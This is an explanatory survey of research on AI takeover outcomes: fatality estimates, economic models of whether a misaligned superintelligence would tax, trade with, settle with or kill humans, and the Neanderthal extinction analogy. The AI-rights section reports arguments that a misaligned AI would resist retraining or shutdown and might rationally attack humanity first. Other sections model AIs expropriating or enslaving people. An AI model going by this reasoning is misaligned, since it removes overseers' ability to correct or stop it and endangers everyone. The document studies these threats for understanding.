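In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on the whole argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates how many people alive today would die during or after a takeover in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. His percentages are guesses, and he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he states each guess separately so readers can see which ones they disagree with.

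1. If the AIs have no reason to keep humans alive, their industry will kill everyone. Sparing people would probably delay that industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This would cost well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.
2. The AIs have at least a small motive to spare people with a probability of about 85%. They may care slightly themselves, or other parties may reward them for it.
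3. A small motive fails to save people about 20% of the time. There is also a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which brings the failure rate down to about 15%. People therefore get through the industrial expansion with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Greenblatt makes it 75%, since some AIs may not want to expand quickly.
4. In the other 25% of cases industry kills a large fraction of humanity, and these include a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
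5. AIs that actively want people dead add about 4% to the chance of extinction. Killing during the takeover itself adds about 5%.

The total chance of extinction is roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes, which adds 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of all living people.

The loss in the first step sounds implausibly small because it is measured against the AI's very long future. Galaxies take billions of years to drift out of reach, and one billion years contains twelve billion months.

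The extinction estimate depends most on the 85% in the second step. A reader who commented under the notes put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10–15%. On that view, the AIs would have no motive to spare anyone in at least 85% of takeovers, and by Greenblatt's first step nearly all of those would end in extinction. This change alone raises the risk from 25% to about 85%, while doubling the risk from AIs that want people dead would add only about four percentage points.

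Expected deaths also depend heavily on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt says it could kill most people or almost nobody, and uses an average of 25%. If we keep his other guesses and treat the causes of death as independent, expected deaths would be about a third of humanity with a bloodless takeover and about three-quarters with one that killed 60% of people.

Part of the 85% also rests on parties nobody has observed. Aliens who value human survival might reward an AI for keeping humans alive when they meet it. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He thinks it would be enough for a tiny fraction of such beings to care. The sceptical reader replied that they would have to care about humans in particular, rather than be just as content with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.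 This seems very hard to settle today, so the estimate should be given correspondingly little weight.

Greenblatt has revised his estimates. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a 33% chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to 20%, which means the chance of extinction could be at most 20%. In 2025, he put the chance of extinction at 25%.

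### Why a little care might not be enough

An agent that cares slightly about something may still give it nothing. A person who likes tea but likes coffee better may drink coffee every morning. Suppose an AI can reach ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, or 10²¹ stars in all, and sparing humanity would mean giving up a billionth of them, or a trillion stars. If the AI simply adds up value, and values each of eight billion people as highly as 100 stars, then humanity is worth 800 billion stars to it. It will let everyone die and keep the trillion. If sparing people required a hundred times fewer stars, the same AI would spare them.

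An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor concerns would instead give up the billionth however many stars that came to, as a rich person may give 1% to charity without asking what else the money could buy. Greenblatt's estimate assumes something close to this, and he acknowledges that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences. Humans sometimes set aside a fixed share and sometimes weigh the alternatives, so they give little guidance about which an AI would do.

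Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different problem in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement. An AI could have some humanlike values without having a weak version of all of them. Its preferences would also interact, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to alter them. Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" could be interpreted in many ways. As illustrations rather than predictions, they suggest that the AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. A superintelligence would certainly understand that people dislike such outcomes, but they argue that it might not care about that particular dislike.

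An impatient AI would lose far more by sparing humans. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose nearly a thousandth of all future value from a month's delay, close to a million times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth. Greenblatt replies that very impatient AIs would also be less interested in a long campaign to take over the world and more willing to make deals with humans.

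Competition could have an even larger effect. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and how much each one wins depends on its size. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it ends up half the size of the other, and its share falls from a half to a third. Both could pause together and lose almost nothing, but each would have to trust the other to stop, which is the commitment problem again. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected no long struggle over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner could spare people without falling behind, though he doubts that it would want to. Having several powerful AIs might make it more likely that at least one cares about people, but it could also mean that an AI loses more by acting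 on that care.

Other critics point out that humans would fight back. If an AI's factories began to warm the seas, governments would surely attack the factories. Either they would win, or the AI would have to crush them and would then have a reason to make sure they could never try again. This makes a middling death toll less likely. Greenblatt's 50% is an average, and the actual share killed could well be close to zero or close to 100%. But the objection is strongest against an AI that expands before it is fully in control. An AI that had already disarmed people, and had even a small wish to keep them alive, could move them out of the way first.

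Weaker minds might also be displaced through neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very minor aims that are unrelated to their main work, even when these take very little effort. A firm may sincerely prefer not to crush the snails on its building site and still never assign anyone to move them. He thinks AIs might be better than firms at attending to such details, and considers it plausible but unlikely that they would never get round to saving humanity.

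### What would be left of coexistence

Survival, the first grade of coexistence, takes the fewest resources for an AI to provide, but some versions of it are grim. An AI with only a very faint motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run the copies as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts this as survival only for people who would accept it on reflection. Preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

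Self-government would require an AI that cares about what people want, not just that they exist. It would again take few resources, even with the policing needed to stop people from building a rival. Shulman estimated that several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. But a slightly distorted form of care would do the most damage to self-government. For example, an AI could keep everyone healthy but write society's rules to suit its own idea of human welfare.

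A little care would do almost nothing to bring about the third grade, in which humans hold a real share of power over the common future. Humans with that power could block things the AI wanted, and it could lose far more than a billionth of its resources as a result. Greenblatt assumes in his estimate that the AIs have taken that power, and he expects humans to remain disempowered even where most of them survive. Humans would have leverage only if they had something the AI needed and could not simply take.

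## The case that coexistence would pay

Several writers think a superintelligence with no concern for people might still leave them alive, and perhaps free, because it would get more out of them that way. Their case is based on human work, the most obvious thing people could offer. An AI could seize a factory, but it could not force its engineers to work willingly. Economists also have a standard argument that even someone who is better at everything should want to buy other people's work.

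### Comparative advantage and its limits

David Ricardo published the theory of *comparative advantage* in 1817 to explain trade between countries. According to the theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Each side should make whatever requires it to give up the least of the other things it could have made.

Suppose that in one day an AI can produce either 1,000 chip designs or 100 tonnes of zinc, while a human team can produce either 1 design or 10 tonnes of zinc. The AI is a thousand times better at designing and ten times better at mining. But it gives up 10 designs for every tonne of zinc it mines, while the humans give up only a tenth of a design. Both sides therefore gain from trading at any rate between 0.1 and 10 designs per tonne. If the AI trades 50 designs for 10 tonnes, it avoids giving up 100 designs to mine the zinc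 itself, and the team gets 50 designs for a day in which it could have made one.

Comparative advantage determines who should make what, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. The AI in the example pays well because its time is scarce. But its owner could copy it onto another computer, and the AI would then pay no more for human zinc than it would cost to mine the same zinc with a copy and some robots. As computers and robots got cheaper, that price could fall below the price of the miners' food, and the miners would starve despite still having a comparative advantage in zinc.

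Ricardo's argument also compares trading with leaving each other alone. It does not show that trading beats taking the other side's mine.

Something like the first problem happened to working horses. Lorries and tractors never made horses completely useless, and there was always some price at which a farmer would have hired one more. But once horses' work no longer covered the cost of their feed and stabling, owners stopped breeding replacements. Europe has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890, and the world has about 40% fewer. Many of those left do things that people specifically want horses to do, such as racing. Some human jobs, such as nursing and professional football, may last because people likewise want humans to do them, but an AI that doesn't care about people gains nothing from having a human in those jobs.

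The comparison with horses is too gloomy in one respect. Unlike horses, people can own land or shares and live on the income even if nobody wants their labour, as long as the superintelligence respects their property.

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want, and an ant may be unable to remember a deal for five minutes. Sceptics often cite the lack of trade with ants as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us, but Grace argues that ants could do plenty of useful jobs that nobody can make them do by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor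 of a small cafeteria for that money, which is much cheaper than a human cleaner. Unlike ants, AIs can talk to us, and even people with no skills could sell an AI something by agreeing to move out of its way, so that it wouldn't have to spend effort killing them.

But Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that people could then be less useful to it than ants could be to us. We can't build a robot as small and capable as an ant, but a superintelligence could probably build one as capable as a plumber. Her argument therefore best fits a period when AI is already very powerful but still lacks some human skills, and she thinks people might keep several niche uses for a while.

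### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, finds several reasons why an AI strong enough to rob people might at least hold back, even though it has no obvious reason to pay them. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc to do so, but people own the zinc. He then removes humanity's defences one by one.

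At first, governments can still punish an AI that steals, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity. The AI will buy zinc rather than steal it if punishment would leave it worse off than trading, and if it expects people to carry out the punishment. People will do so only if punishing the AI harms them less than letting it steal.

Next, the AI becomes too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. An AI that cares enough about its future income will therefore take only part of the zinc and leave people enough to make them stay.

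In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit passing through a village will take everything, while a bandit who settles down to rule it gets more by taking a part each year. Olson called such a ruler's stake in its subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. The AI has three options. It can trade fairly and gain *E* each year, or tax people and gain *T* each year. Or it can steal everything and gain *S* in the first year but only *s* in each later year, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The payoffs rank as follows:

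S > T > s > E

The AI never trades, since taxing always brings in more. Whether it taxes or steals depends on its patience, which the model expresses as a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the AI values a tonne of zinc next year at 90% of a tonne today. Taxing for ever is worth T / (1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose theft brings 100 tonnes in the first year and 10 in each later year, while a tax brings 40 tonnes every year. Taxing is then the better choice if the AI's discount factor, δ, is above 60/90, or two-thirds. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values taxing at 400 tonnes and stealing at 190, so it taxes. An AI with a δ of 0.5 values taxing at 80 tonnes and stealing at 110, so it steals.

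A real ruler could choose any tax rate, and extending the model slightly shows how patience would affect the choice. Suppose people produce 100 tonnes this year, and in every later year produce 100 tonnes minus one tonne for each percentage point of tax. If the AI must set one permanent rate, its best choice is 50% divided by δ. An AI with a δ of 0.9 takes about 56%, one with a δ of 0.6 takes about 83%, and one with a δ of 0.5 or less takes everything. Even a perfectly patient AI takes half. People then produce 50 tonnes a year and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have without a ruler.

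Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would give slaves food, medical care and education if that raised their output. He also thinks an AI might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax, because people invest more when they expect to keep some of the proceeds. An encompassing interest can therefore give an AI reason to let people survive, which is the first grade of coexistence, and perhaps to allow some self-government where free people are more productive, but it gives the AI no reason to share power over anything else.

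The last case is an AI with only one chance to take what people have. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so people can refuse to produce more than they need to live until it pays in advance. Thompson took this idea from a study of how communities in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits. The AI will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Otherwise it ignores people and leaves them poor. People who are paid in advance do better than they would under the lone ruler, even though this case is supposed to be the bleakest. The result also depends on the AI being unable to force anyone to work, and on nobody producing a surplus before being paid.

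### How likely the three failures are

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave for a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. If any one of these conditions does not hold, the AI has a reason not to take everything.

Coexistence would stop paying only after three failures, but these could easily have a common cause. If the first superintelligence prevents any rival from arising, as MIRI and Bostrom think it could, people lose the power to punish it and the chance to leave it at the same time, so coexistence would depend only on its patience.

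Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI can care about every future year equally and still be impatient. If its industry doubles every year, a tonne of zinc invested today will be worth two tonnes next year, so it should value next year's zinc at half of today's. That is a δ of 0.5, at which the AI takes everything in both of the examples above. It would become more patient when growth slowed, though by then it might have robots to do the mining. Some alignment researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs should be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that a short-sighted AI that did gain power would be the worst kind of ruler.

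### What a person costs

All of this assumes that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence could mine zinc itself but would do better to use its processing power for something like interstellar engineering. But if the AI is free to take what it likes, coexistence benefits it only if human output is also worth more than the resources people use.

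A human body needs only 100 watts, but it gets them from crops, which are bad at capturing sunlight. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that land would supply about 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run a dozen or more of today's AI chips day and night. An AI short of land would therefore compare the value of one person's work with that of a dozen chips. For most people doing most jobs, the person's work would probably be worth less.

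An early superintelligence, though, would have plenty of land but too few chips, solar panels and robots, and it would need people to build more. It could cover the deserts with panels before it touched any farmland. Feeding people would then use almost none of its resources, and their work could be very valuable. This might not last long. A solar-powered industry that started at humanity's current power use and doubled every year would outgrow the Sahara in two or three years.

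Even if humans were useful to an AI on average, it might not have a reason to keep all of them alive. An AI that needed ten million skilled technicians would have a reason to keep them alive, along with anyone they refused to work without, but not the other eight billion people. Human governments support children, pensioners and people too ill to work, partly because voters care about them. A ruler interested only in output would support the children if it expected to need them later. It would support pensioners and the ill only if neglecting them made the workers less productive.

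### Whether selection could favour helpful AIs

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether helpful behaviour could spread among AIs by natural selection, as traits spread among animals, even if the AIs may not reason about humans at all. They start from Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines would treat people kindly for as long as the machines depended on them.

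Dependence alone is not enough to make helping spread. Suppose some AIs help people, who become richer and build more computers. Selfish AIs can use the extra computers too, without putting any effort into helping, so they multiply faster than the helpful ones. Helping spreads only if people give helpful AIs something they deny to selfish ones.

In the model, a *lineage* is a group of AI copies that share a trained network and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people or spends everything on multiplying. In each cycle of training and release, a failure, such as a flaw in the shared network, hits the whole lineage with probability *p*. People then restore some of the copies and try to pick the helpful ones.

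A lineage of AI copies that never help people grows fastest in normal times. But if it cannot restore itself and people restore only helpful copies, the first failure that hits every copy wipes it out. Over the long run, the most successful lineage has some copies that help and some that don't. The helpful copies slow its growth slightly, but they let it recover from a rare failure that would otherwise end it.

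If people never pick the wrong copies and offer no other reward, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p) × h,

where *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by the capacity that people have to restore it. Suppose a failure has a 2% chance of happening in each cycle and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. With no ability to restore itself, a lineage does best when 20% of its copies help.

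In the model, selection favours helping only if people distinguish helpful copies from selfish ones accurately and the AI has limited ability to restore itself. With these numbers, people have to restore more than about 86% of helpful copies and less than about 14% of selfish ones, even if the AI cannot restore itself. Once self-restoration, *h*, reaches about 0.2, selection does not favour helping however accurate people are. AI would thus lose its reason to help while people could still restore five times as much as it could alone.

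Lo and Zhao describe several ways a population of AIs could cross these thresholds. A lineage might put resources into repairing itself. It might also cross them just by growing. If human repair capacity stays the same while the number of copies doubles, each copy can expect half as much help from people, and *h* doubles. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who don't check get most of the same benefits.

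Even if selection favours some helping, it may not be enough for people to survive. Selection favours the share of helpful copies that best protects the AI lineage, which may be far from the share people need. Suppose one selfish copy harms people as much as one helpful copy benefits them, and the AI population keeps growing faster than the human population. People then need more than half of the copies to be helpful. If selection favours 20%, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero, even with those copies still helping.

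Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions at random and found that selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. They chose the ranges for illustration, so the figure doesn't estimate humanity's chances. It rose to 36.4% when people regularly gave an extra 20% of normal resources to the AIs they judged helpful. Large enough rewards can make helping the best policy for every copy. If people identify helpful copies correctly 90% of the time, a bonus of 12.5% offsets the 10% a copy loses by helping. Such rewards work even for a lineage that can repair itself, provided that people still control resources it wants.

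Complete dependence also protects people because shared failures hit the AIs harder. If AIs cannot restore themselves and a shrinking humanity can restore fewer of them, their numbers collapse before people die out. If AIs can grow without people, the outcome may depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the outcome depended on when the failures happened, and humans came out ahead in 52% of runs.

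Much of this might not apply to a superintelligence. The model assumes that copies in a lineage act independently. If they all act together, as copies of one mind well might, helping becomes all or nothing. Selection can also be very slow. In the simulations of what happens after people stop controlling AI, populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to settle down. A superintelligence that understood the arrangement could also help people only until it had learned to repair itself. The model applies better to ordinary AI systems in a competitive market, where companies and customers already decide which ones to keep running. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) also finds that mutual benefit is stable under the right amount of governance, and that domination is a danger without it.

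### Legal rights for AIs

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If it has the wrong goals, its owner will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the AI will want to prevent this because either would stop it from achieving those goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this puts the two sides in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate this. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

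| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans hold back, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans, so both attack and get 1. Each would have got 3 if both had held back.

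A law against harming people would not change this, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little to lose from further punishment. A right not to be switched off would not necessarily help either, because it mostly moves value from one side to the other. In the example, it might raise the AI's payoff from peace to 4 and lower humanity's to 2, but both sides would still get 5 from a successful surprise attack. The AI also could not be sure that people would keep respecting the right.

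Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But ordinary courts can enforce small bargains that benefit both sides, in which people might, for example, trade computing power for a cancer drug. Suppose that, for each side, peace without trade is worth 3 units and a surprise attack is worth 5. If trade adds 1 unit a year, peace is worth more than an attack once trade lasts more than two years, and ten years of trade raise its value to 13. Owning property also gives an AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties can deter it.

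Fighting is still the best response to an attack in this new game, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help create that expectation, because it gives millions of people the same idea of what everyone else will do.

One worry is that AIs would use their property to become more powerful and then attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that the gains from trade make this less likely than it seems, and that the law could punish AIs for building up dangerous power. A harder problem is that a known end to trade would bring back the commitment problem. Suppose both sides knew that the AI would have no use for people after ten years. It would do best to trade until then and attack afterwards. People who foresaw this would do better to attack a little earlier, the AI would want to attack earlier still, and so on, until each side had reason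 to attack immediately. Cooperation can survive if the end is very far away or if nobody knows when it will come, and Salib and Goldstein believe comparative advantage could keep people useful for much longer than most expect.

They intend their proposal for AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on both sides that might include some superintelligences. But they accept that a system able to reliably overpower humanity "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them.

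### A settlement without trade

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued that a misaligned AI would probably negotiate with people even if it had the power to wipe them out. As in Fearon's theory of war, a settlement should leave both sides better off because fighting is wasteful. Barnett sees no good reason to expect the usual obstacles to a settlement between humans and AI: uncertainty about each other's strength, promises that can't be trusted and prizes that can't be divided. He has still put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, if AI transforms the world this century.

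Unlike trade, a settlement does not require people to be useful, only to be hard to defeat. But the AI will never give up more in a settlement than it would lose in a war. If winning would use up 1% of its resources, people could get 1% at most.

Early on, 1% of the AI's resources would be far too little. Eight billion people living as densely as the population of Bangladesh would take up about 4% of the world's land, not counting the land needed to grow their food, and farming now uses about a third of the world's land. After a century of rapid growth, 1% would be more than enough for everyone. People would therefore need a deal that gave them their share later, and the AI would have to keep its promise after it had become even stronger. Barnett's claim that commitment poses no special difficulty is the weakest part of his case. One possible remedy is a device that would destroy something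 the AI valued if it broke the agreement, but a superintelligence would have to be unable to disable the device or do without it.

The other causes of war look nearly as dangerous. An AI might know humanity's strength accurately while people badly underestimated the AI's. It could demonstrate its abilities, but a convincing demonstration might kill a lot of people or reveal a weapon that would work only once. Some governments might also reject terms that others would accept, and a few could draw everyone into a war.

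### When AI no longer needs people

The models differ most over an AI that can run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Thompson argues that such an AI would have little reason to steal from people, because it would want nothing they produce, and no reason to look after them. He accepts that its industry could do them great harm as a side effect, and suggests that they might pay it to cause less. It is hard to see what they could pay with if they had nothing it wanted.

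Lo and Zhao are more pessimistic, since in their model AIs can stop helping well before they are independent. If the AI population can also outgrow humanity without human support, and its selfish activity does people enough harm, the human population falls towards zero. Salib and Goldstein make no promises about this stage. Trade would have given both sides a reason to keep the peace up to that point, and perhaps left people with property and a legal system that AIs were used to obeying. But the gains from trade can't show whether an AI would keep obeying that system once it could safely win a war.

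Barnett's settlement could outlast the others because it depends on the damage people can do. People's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether AI stops needing them before or after it stops fearing them. If it becomes self-sufficient while governments can still wreck its data centres, it has a reason to offer them concessions, and people might keep their own territory and institutions. If it can defeat people with few losses while it still needs their labour, they are more likely to become the taxed or enslaved subjects of Thompson's lone ruler. Once it neither needs nor fears them, self-interest gives it no reason to spare them, and they can only hope it cares about them at least slightly.

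## What happened to the other human species

When *Homo sapiens* began its lasting spread out of Africa, around 60,000 years ago, other kinds of human were living in Europe and Asia. All of them have since disappeared. The best known are the Neanderthals, whom people who fear superintelligence sometimes cite as a precedent. Nobody disputes that the Neanderthals vanished, but it is much less clear that sapiens was cleverer or killed many of them, although in the popular story a cleverer species wiped out its nearest equal.

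### Who was there, and when they vanished

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years. The Denisovans lived further east. Geneticists identified them in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone found in a Siberian cave. Two smaller species lived on islands: *Homo floresiensis*, about a metre tall, on Flores in Indonesia, and *Homo luzonensis* on Luzon in the Philippines.

| Species | Latest good evidence | Overlap with sapiens |
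|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | About 40,000 years ago in most of Europe | Up to 7,000 years in north-western Europe |
| Denisovans | A rib from the Tibetan Plateau, 48,000 to 32,000 years old | Certain, but of unknown length |
| *H. floresiensis* | Bones from about 60,000 years ago, stone tools from about 50,000 | Unproven |
| *H. luzonensis* | Bones at least 50,000 years old, and possibly more than 130,000 | Unproven |

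The island species may be irrelevant to the argument. Sapiens had probably reached neighbouring parts of South-East Asia before the last *floresiensis* died, but nobody has found evidence that the two species met. The earliest evidence of sapiens in the Flores cave where the *floresiensis* bones were found is about 46,000 years old. The Denisovans certainly met sapiens, because the two had children together, but the Denisovans left so few fossils that nobody can say how they died out.

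The Neanderthal record is much fuller. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans in that region to about 47,000 years ago. If Neanderthals survived until 40,000 years ago, the two species shared the region for some 280 generations.

Neanderthals and sapiens may rarely have been neighbours. Dates for bone tools suggest that Neanderthals had disappeared from Belgium before sapiens arrived. In Italy the two overlapped briefly and had very limited contact, if any, according to *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio*, a 2025 study of fossils from the south of the country. Neanderthals may have survived longest in southern Iberia, where *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) dates their disappearance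 to perhaps 36,000 years ago. Sapiens had not settled there before then.

### Competition without combat

One species can eliminate another without attacking it, just by eating the same food. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*: two species limited by the same resources in the same way cannot both persist indefinitely. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations for competing species in the 1920s:

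dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − aN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − aN₁) / K₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when food is plentiful. K₁ and K₂ are the *carrying capacities*, the numbers the land could feed if the other species were absent. The letter *a* measures how strongly the species compete. If *a* is 0.9, ten members of the other species use up as much of a species' resources as nine of its own members do. The two species could affect each other to different degrees, but a single value keeps the example simple.

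For both species to persist, each must be able to grow when it is rare. Suppose the first species has filled the land, so N₁ equals K₁, and only a few members of the second are left. The first takes up *a*K₁ of the places the second could have occupied, so the second can grow only if K₂ is greater than *a*K₁. Likewise, the first can recover from small numbers only if K₁ is greater than *a*K₂.

Take carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800, with *a* at 0.9. When the first species is at full strength, it takes up 900 places, and the second has only 800, so the second dies out. The first would survive the reverse situation, since 800 competitors would take up only 720 of its 1,000 places. Now let the two species eat more varied food, so that *a* falls to 0.6. The first takes up 600 of the second's 800 places, the second takes up at most 480 of the first's 1,000, and both persist. Their numbers settle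 at

N₁ = (1,000 − 0.6 × 800) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 812

N₂ = (800 − 0.6 × 1,000) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 312

Both species can survive only if *a* is below 0.8. At 0.79, the model leaves the second species with about 27 members, and one bad winter could wipe them out. If *a* is as high as 1.3, neither species can grow when the other is at its full population, so whichever got there first keeps the land. That would have favoured the Neanderthals, who had been in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years.

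*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined the locations and dates of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate, and found that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches. That makes a high value of *a* plausible, but it doesn't explain why the Neanderthals lost rather than modern humans, which requires a difference between the two species, or luck.

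### Better culture or better luck

Better tools and hunting methods would let the same land feed more people, and a larger population can keep more skills alive. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added this feedback between culture and population size to the Lotka–Volterra equations for each species. In their model, a small group of sapiens could displace a larger Neanderthal population of equal mental ability if the sapiens culture was more advanced. This was more likely when populations grew faster than cultures changed, presumably because the Neanderthals then had little time to catch up.

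The model shows that a cultural lead would have been enough. It does not show that sapiens had one.

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate physicist Axel Timmermann tested whether the Neanderthals died out because of competition with sapiens or because abrupt swings in temperature and vegetation during the last ice age starved them. He simulated both species migrating and interacting across a changing landscape, and could reproduce a realistic extinction only by making sapiens considerably better at exploiting scarce food. The climate swings mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole.

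Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes more recent simulations in which climate change also seldom wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming sapiens population grew large. The Neanderthals died out in at least 82% of the runs, but that figure depends on which conditions the researchers chose to simulate, so it is not an estimate of how likely their extinction was.

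Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, doubted that sapiens needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their simulation, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band replaces it. Occasionally the replacement is a sapiens band from Africa. Neither species hunts better, breeds faster or wins more fights.

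The Neanderthals still always disappear if migration runs only from Africa to Europe. Whenever sapiens die out in Europe, more will arrive, but the Neanderthals have no reserve population to replace them. With room for 100 bands, a newly settled sapiens band has about a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually take over the whole continent, so a takeover becomes likely after a few hundred arrivals.

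The main question is whether luck could have worked fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the species coexisted for 12,000 years in Europe and the Levant, the eastern shore of the Mediterranean. For a population of 5,000 living in bands of 50, they would reject their model only if a band's territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. Nobody knows how often territories changed hands. They offer the model as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before crediting sapiens with special talents. Timmermann's result suggests that more than luck was needed, but his model also rests on uncertain assumptions, in his case about food and population growth.

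### Whether Neanderthals were dying out anyway

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals for up to 10,000 years, without including sapiens. They used software that conservation biologists use for endangered species. They took birth rates from living hunter-gatherers and death rates from a standard table that resembles hunter-gatherers' death rates.

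Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of 50. Even if the species had consisted of a hundred such groups, each one would have had to suffer a misfortune with odds of about one in ten. *Allee effects* were far more dangerous. These are the problems that animals have when there are too few of them, such as finding a mate. In the model, the percentage of women who give birth in a year is

33 × N / (N + A)

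where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With 1,000 people and an A of 301, the share falls from 33% to 25%, so the average gap between births grows from three years to four. Many living hunter-gatherers have gaps that long, but in the simulations it was enough to kill off the population every time. The decline also feeds itself, since at 500 people the share would be down to about 21%.

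Vaesen and colleagues showed that Neanderthals could have died out because their population was small, but it had been small for hundreds of thousands of years. Genetic estimates cited in the same paper put their effective population, a measure of genetic diversity that is usually lower than the real headcount, at under 4,000 for most of their history. Yet they died out within seven thousand years of sapiens settling in Europe. That is less than 2% of the time Neanderthals existed, so pure coincidence would be surprising.

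The newest DNA evidence also counts against a slow genetic decline. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained genetic data from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. Only one genome was good enough to test in detail for recent mating between close relatives, and it showed no sign of it. Harmful mutations were no more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, quotes one of the researchers, Benjamin Peter, as saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out". The data make it unlikely that the load of harmful mutations was growing, but Neanderthals could still have carried a heavy load throughout their history, which might have put them at a disadvantage once they had competitors.

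Small numbers and the arrival of sapiens could together have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that incoming groups may have settled between Neanderthal groups and isolated them, making mates and helpers harder to find. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) provides some evidence that isolation mattered. It found that the area suitable for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their population shrank, and proposed that scattered groups could no longer reach the best land or exchange members. Sapiens would then have harmed the Neanderthals more by separating their groups than by killing them.

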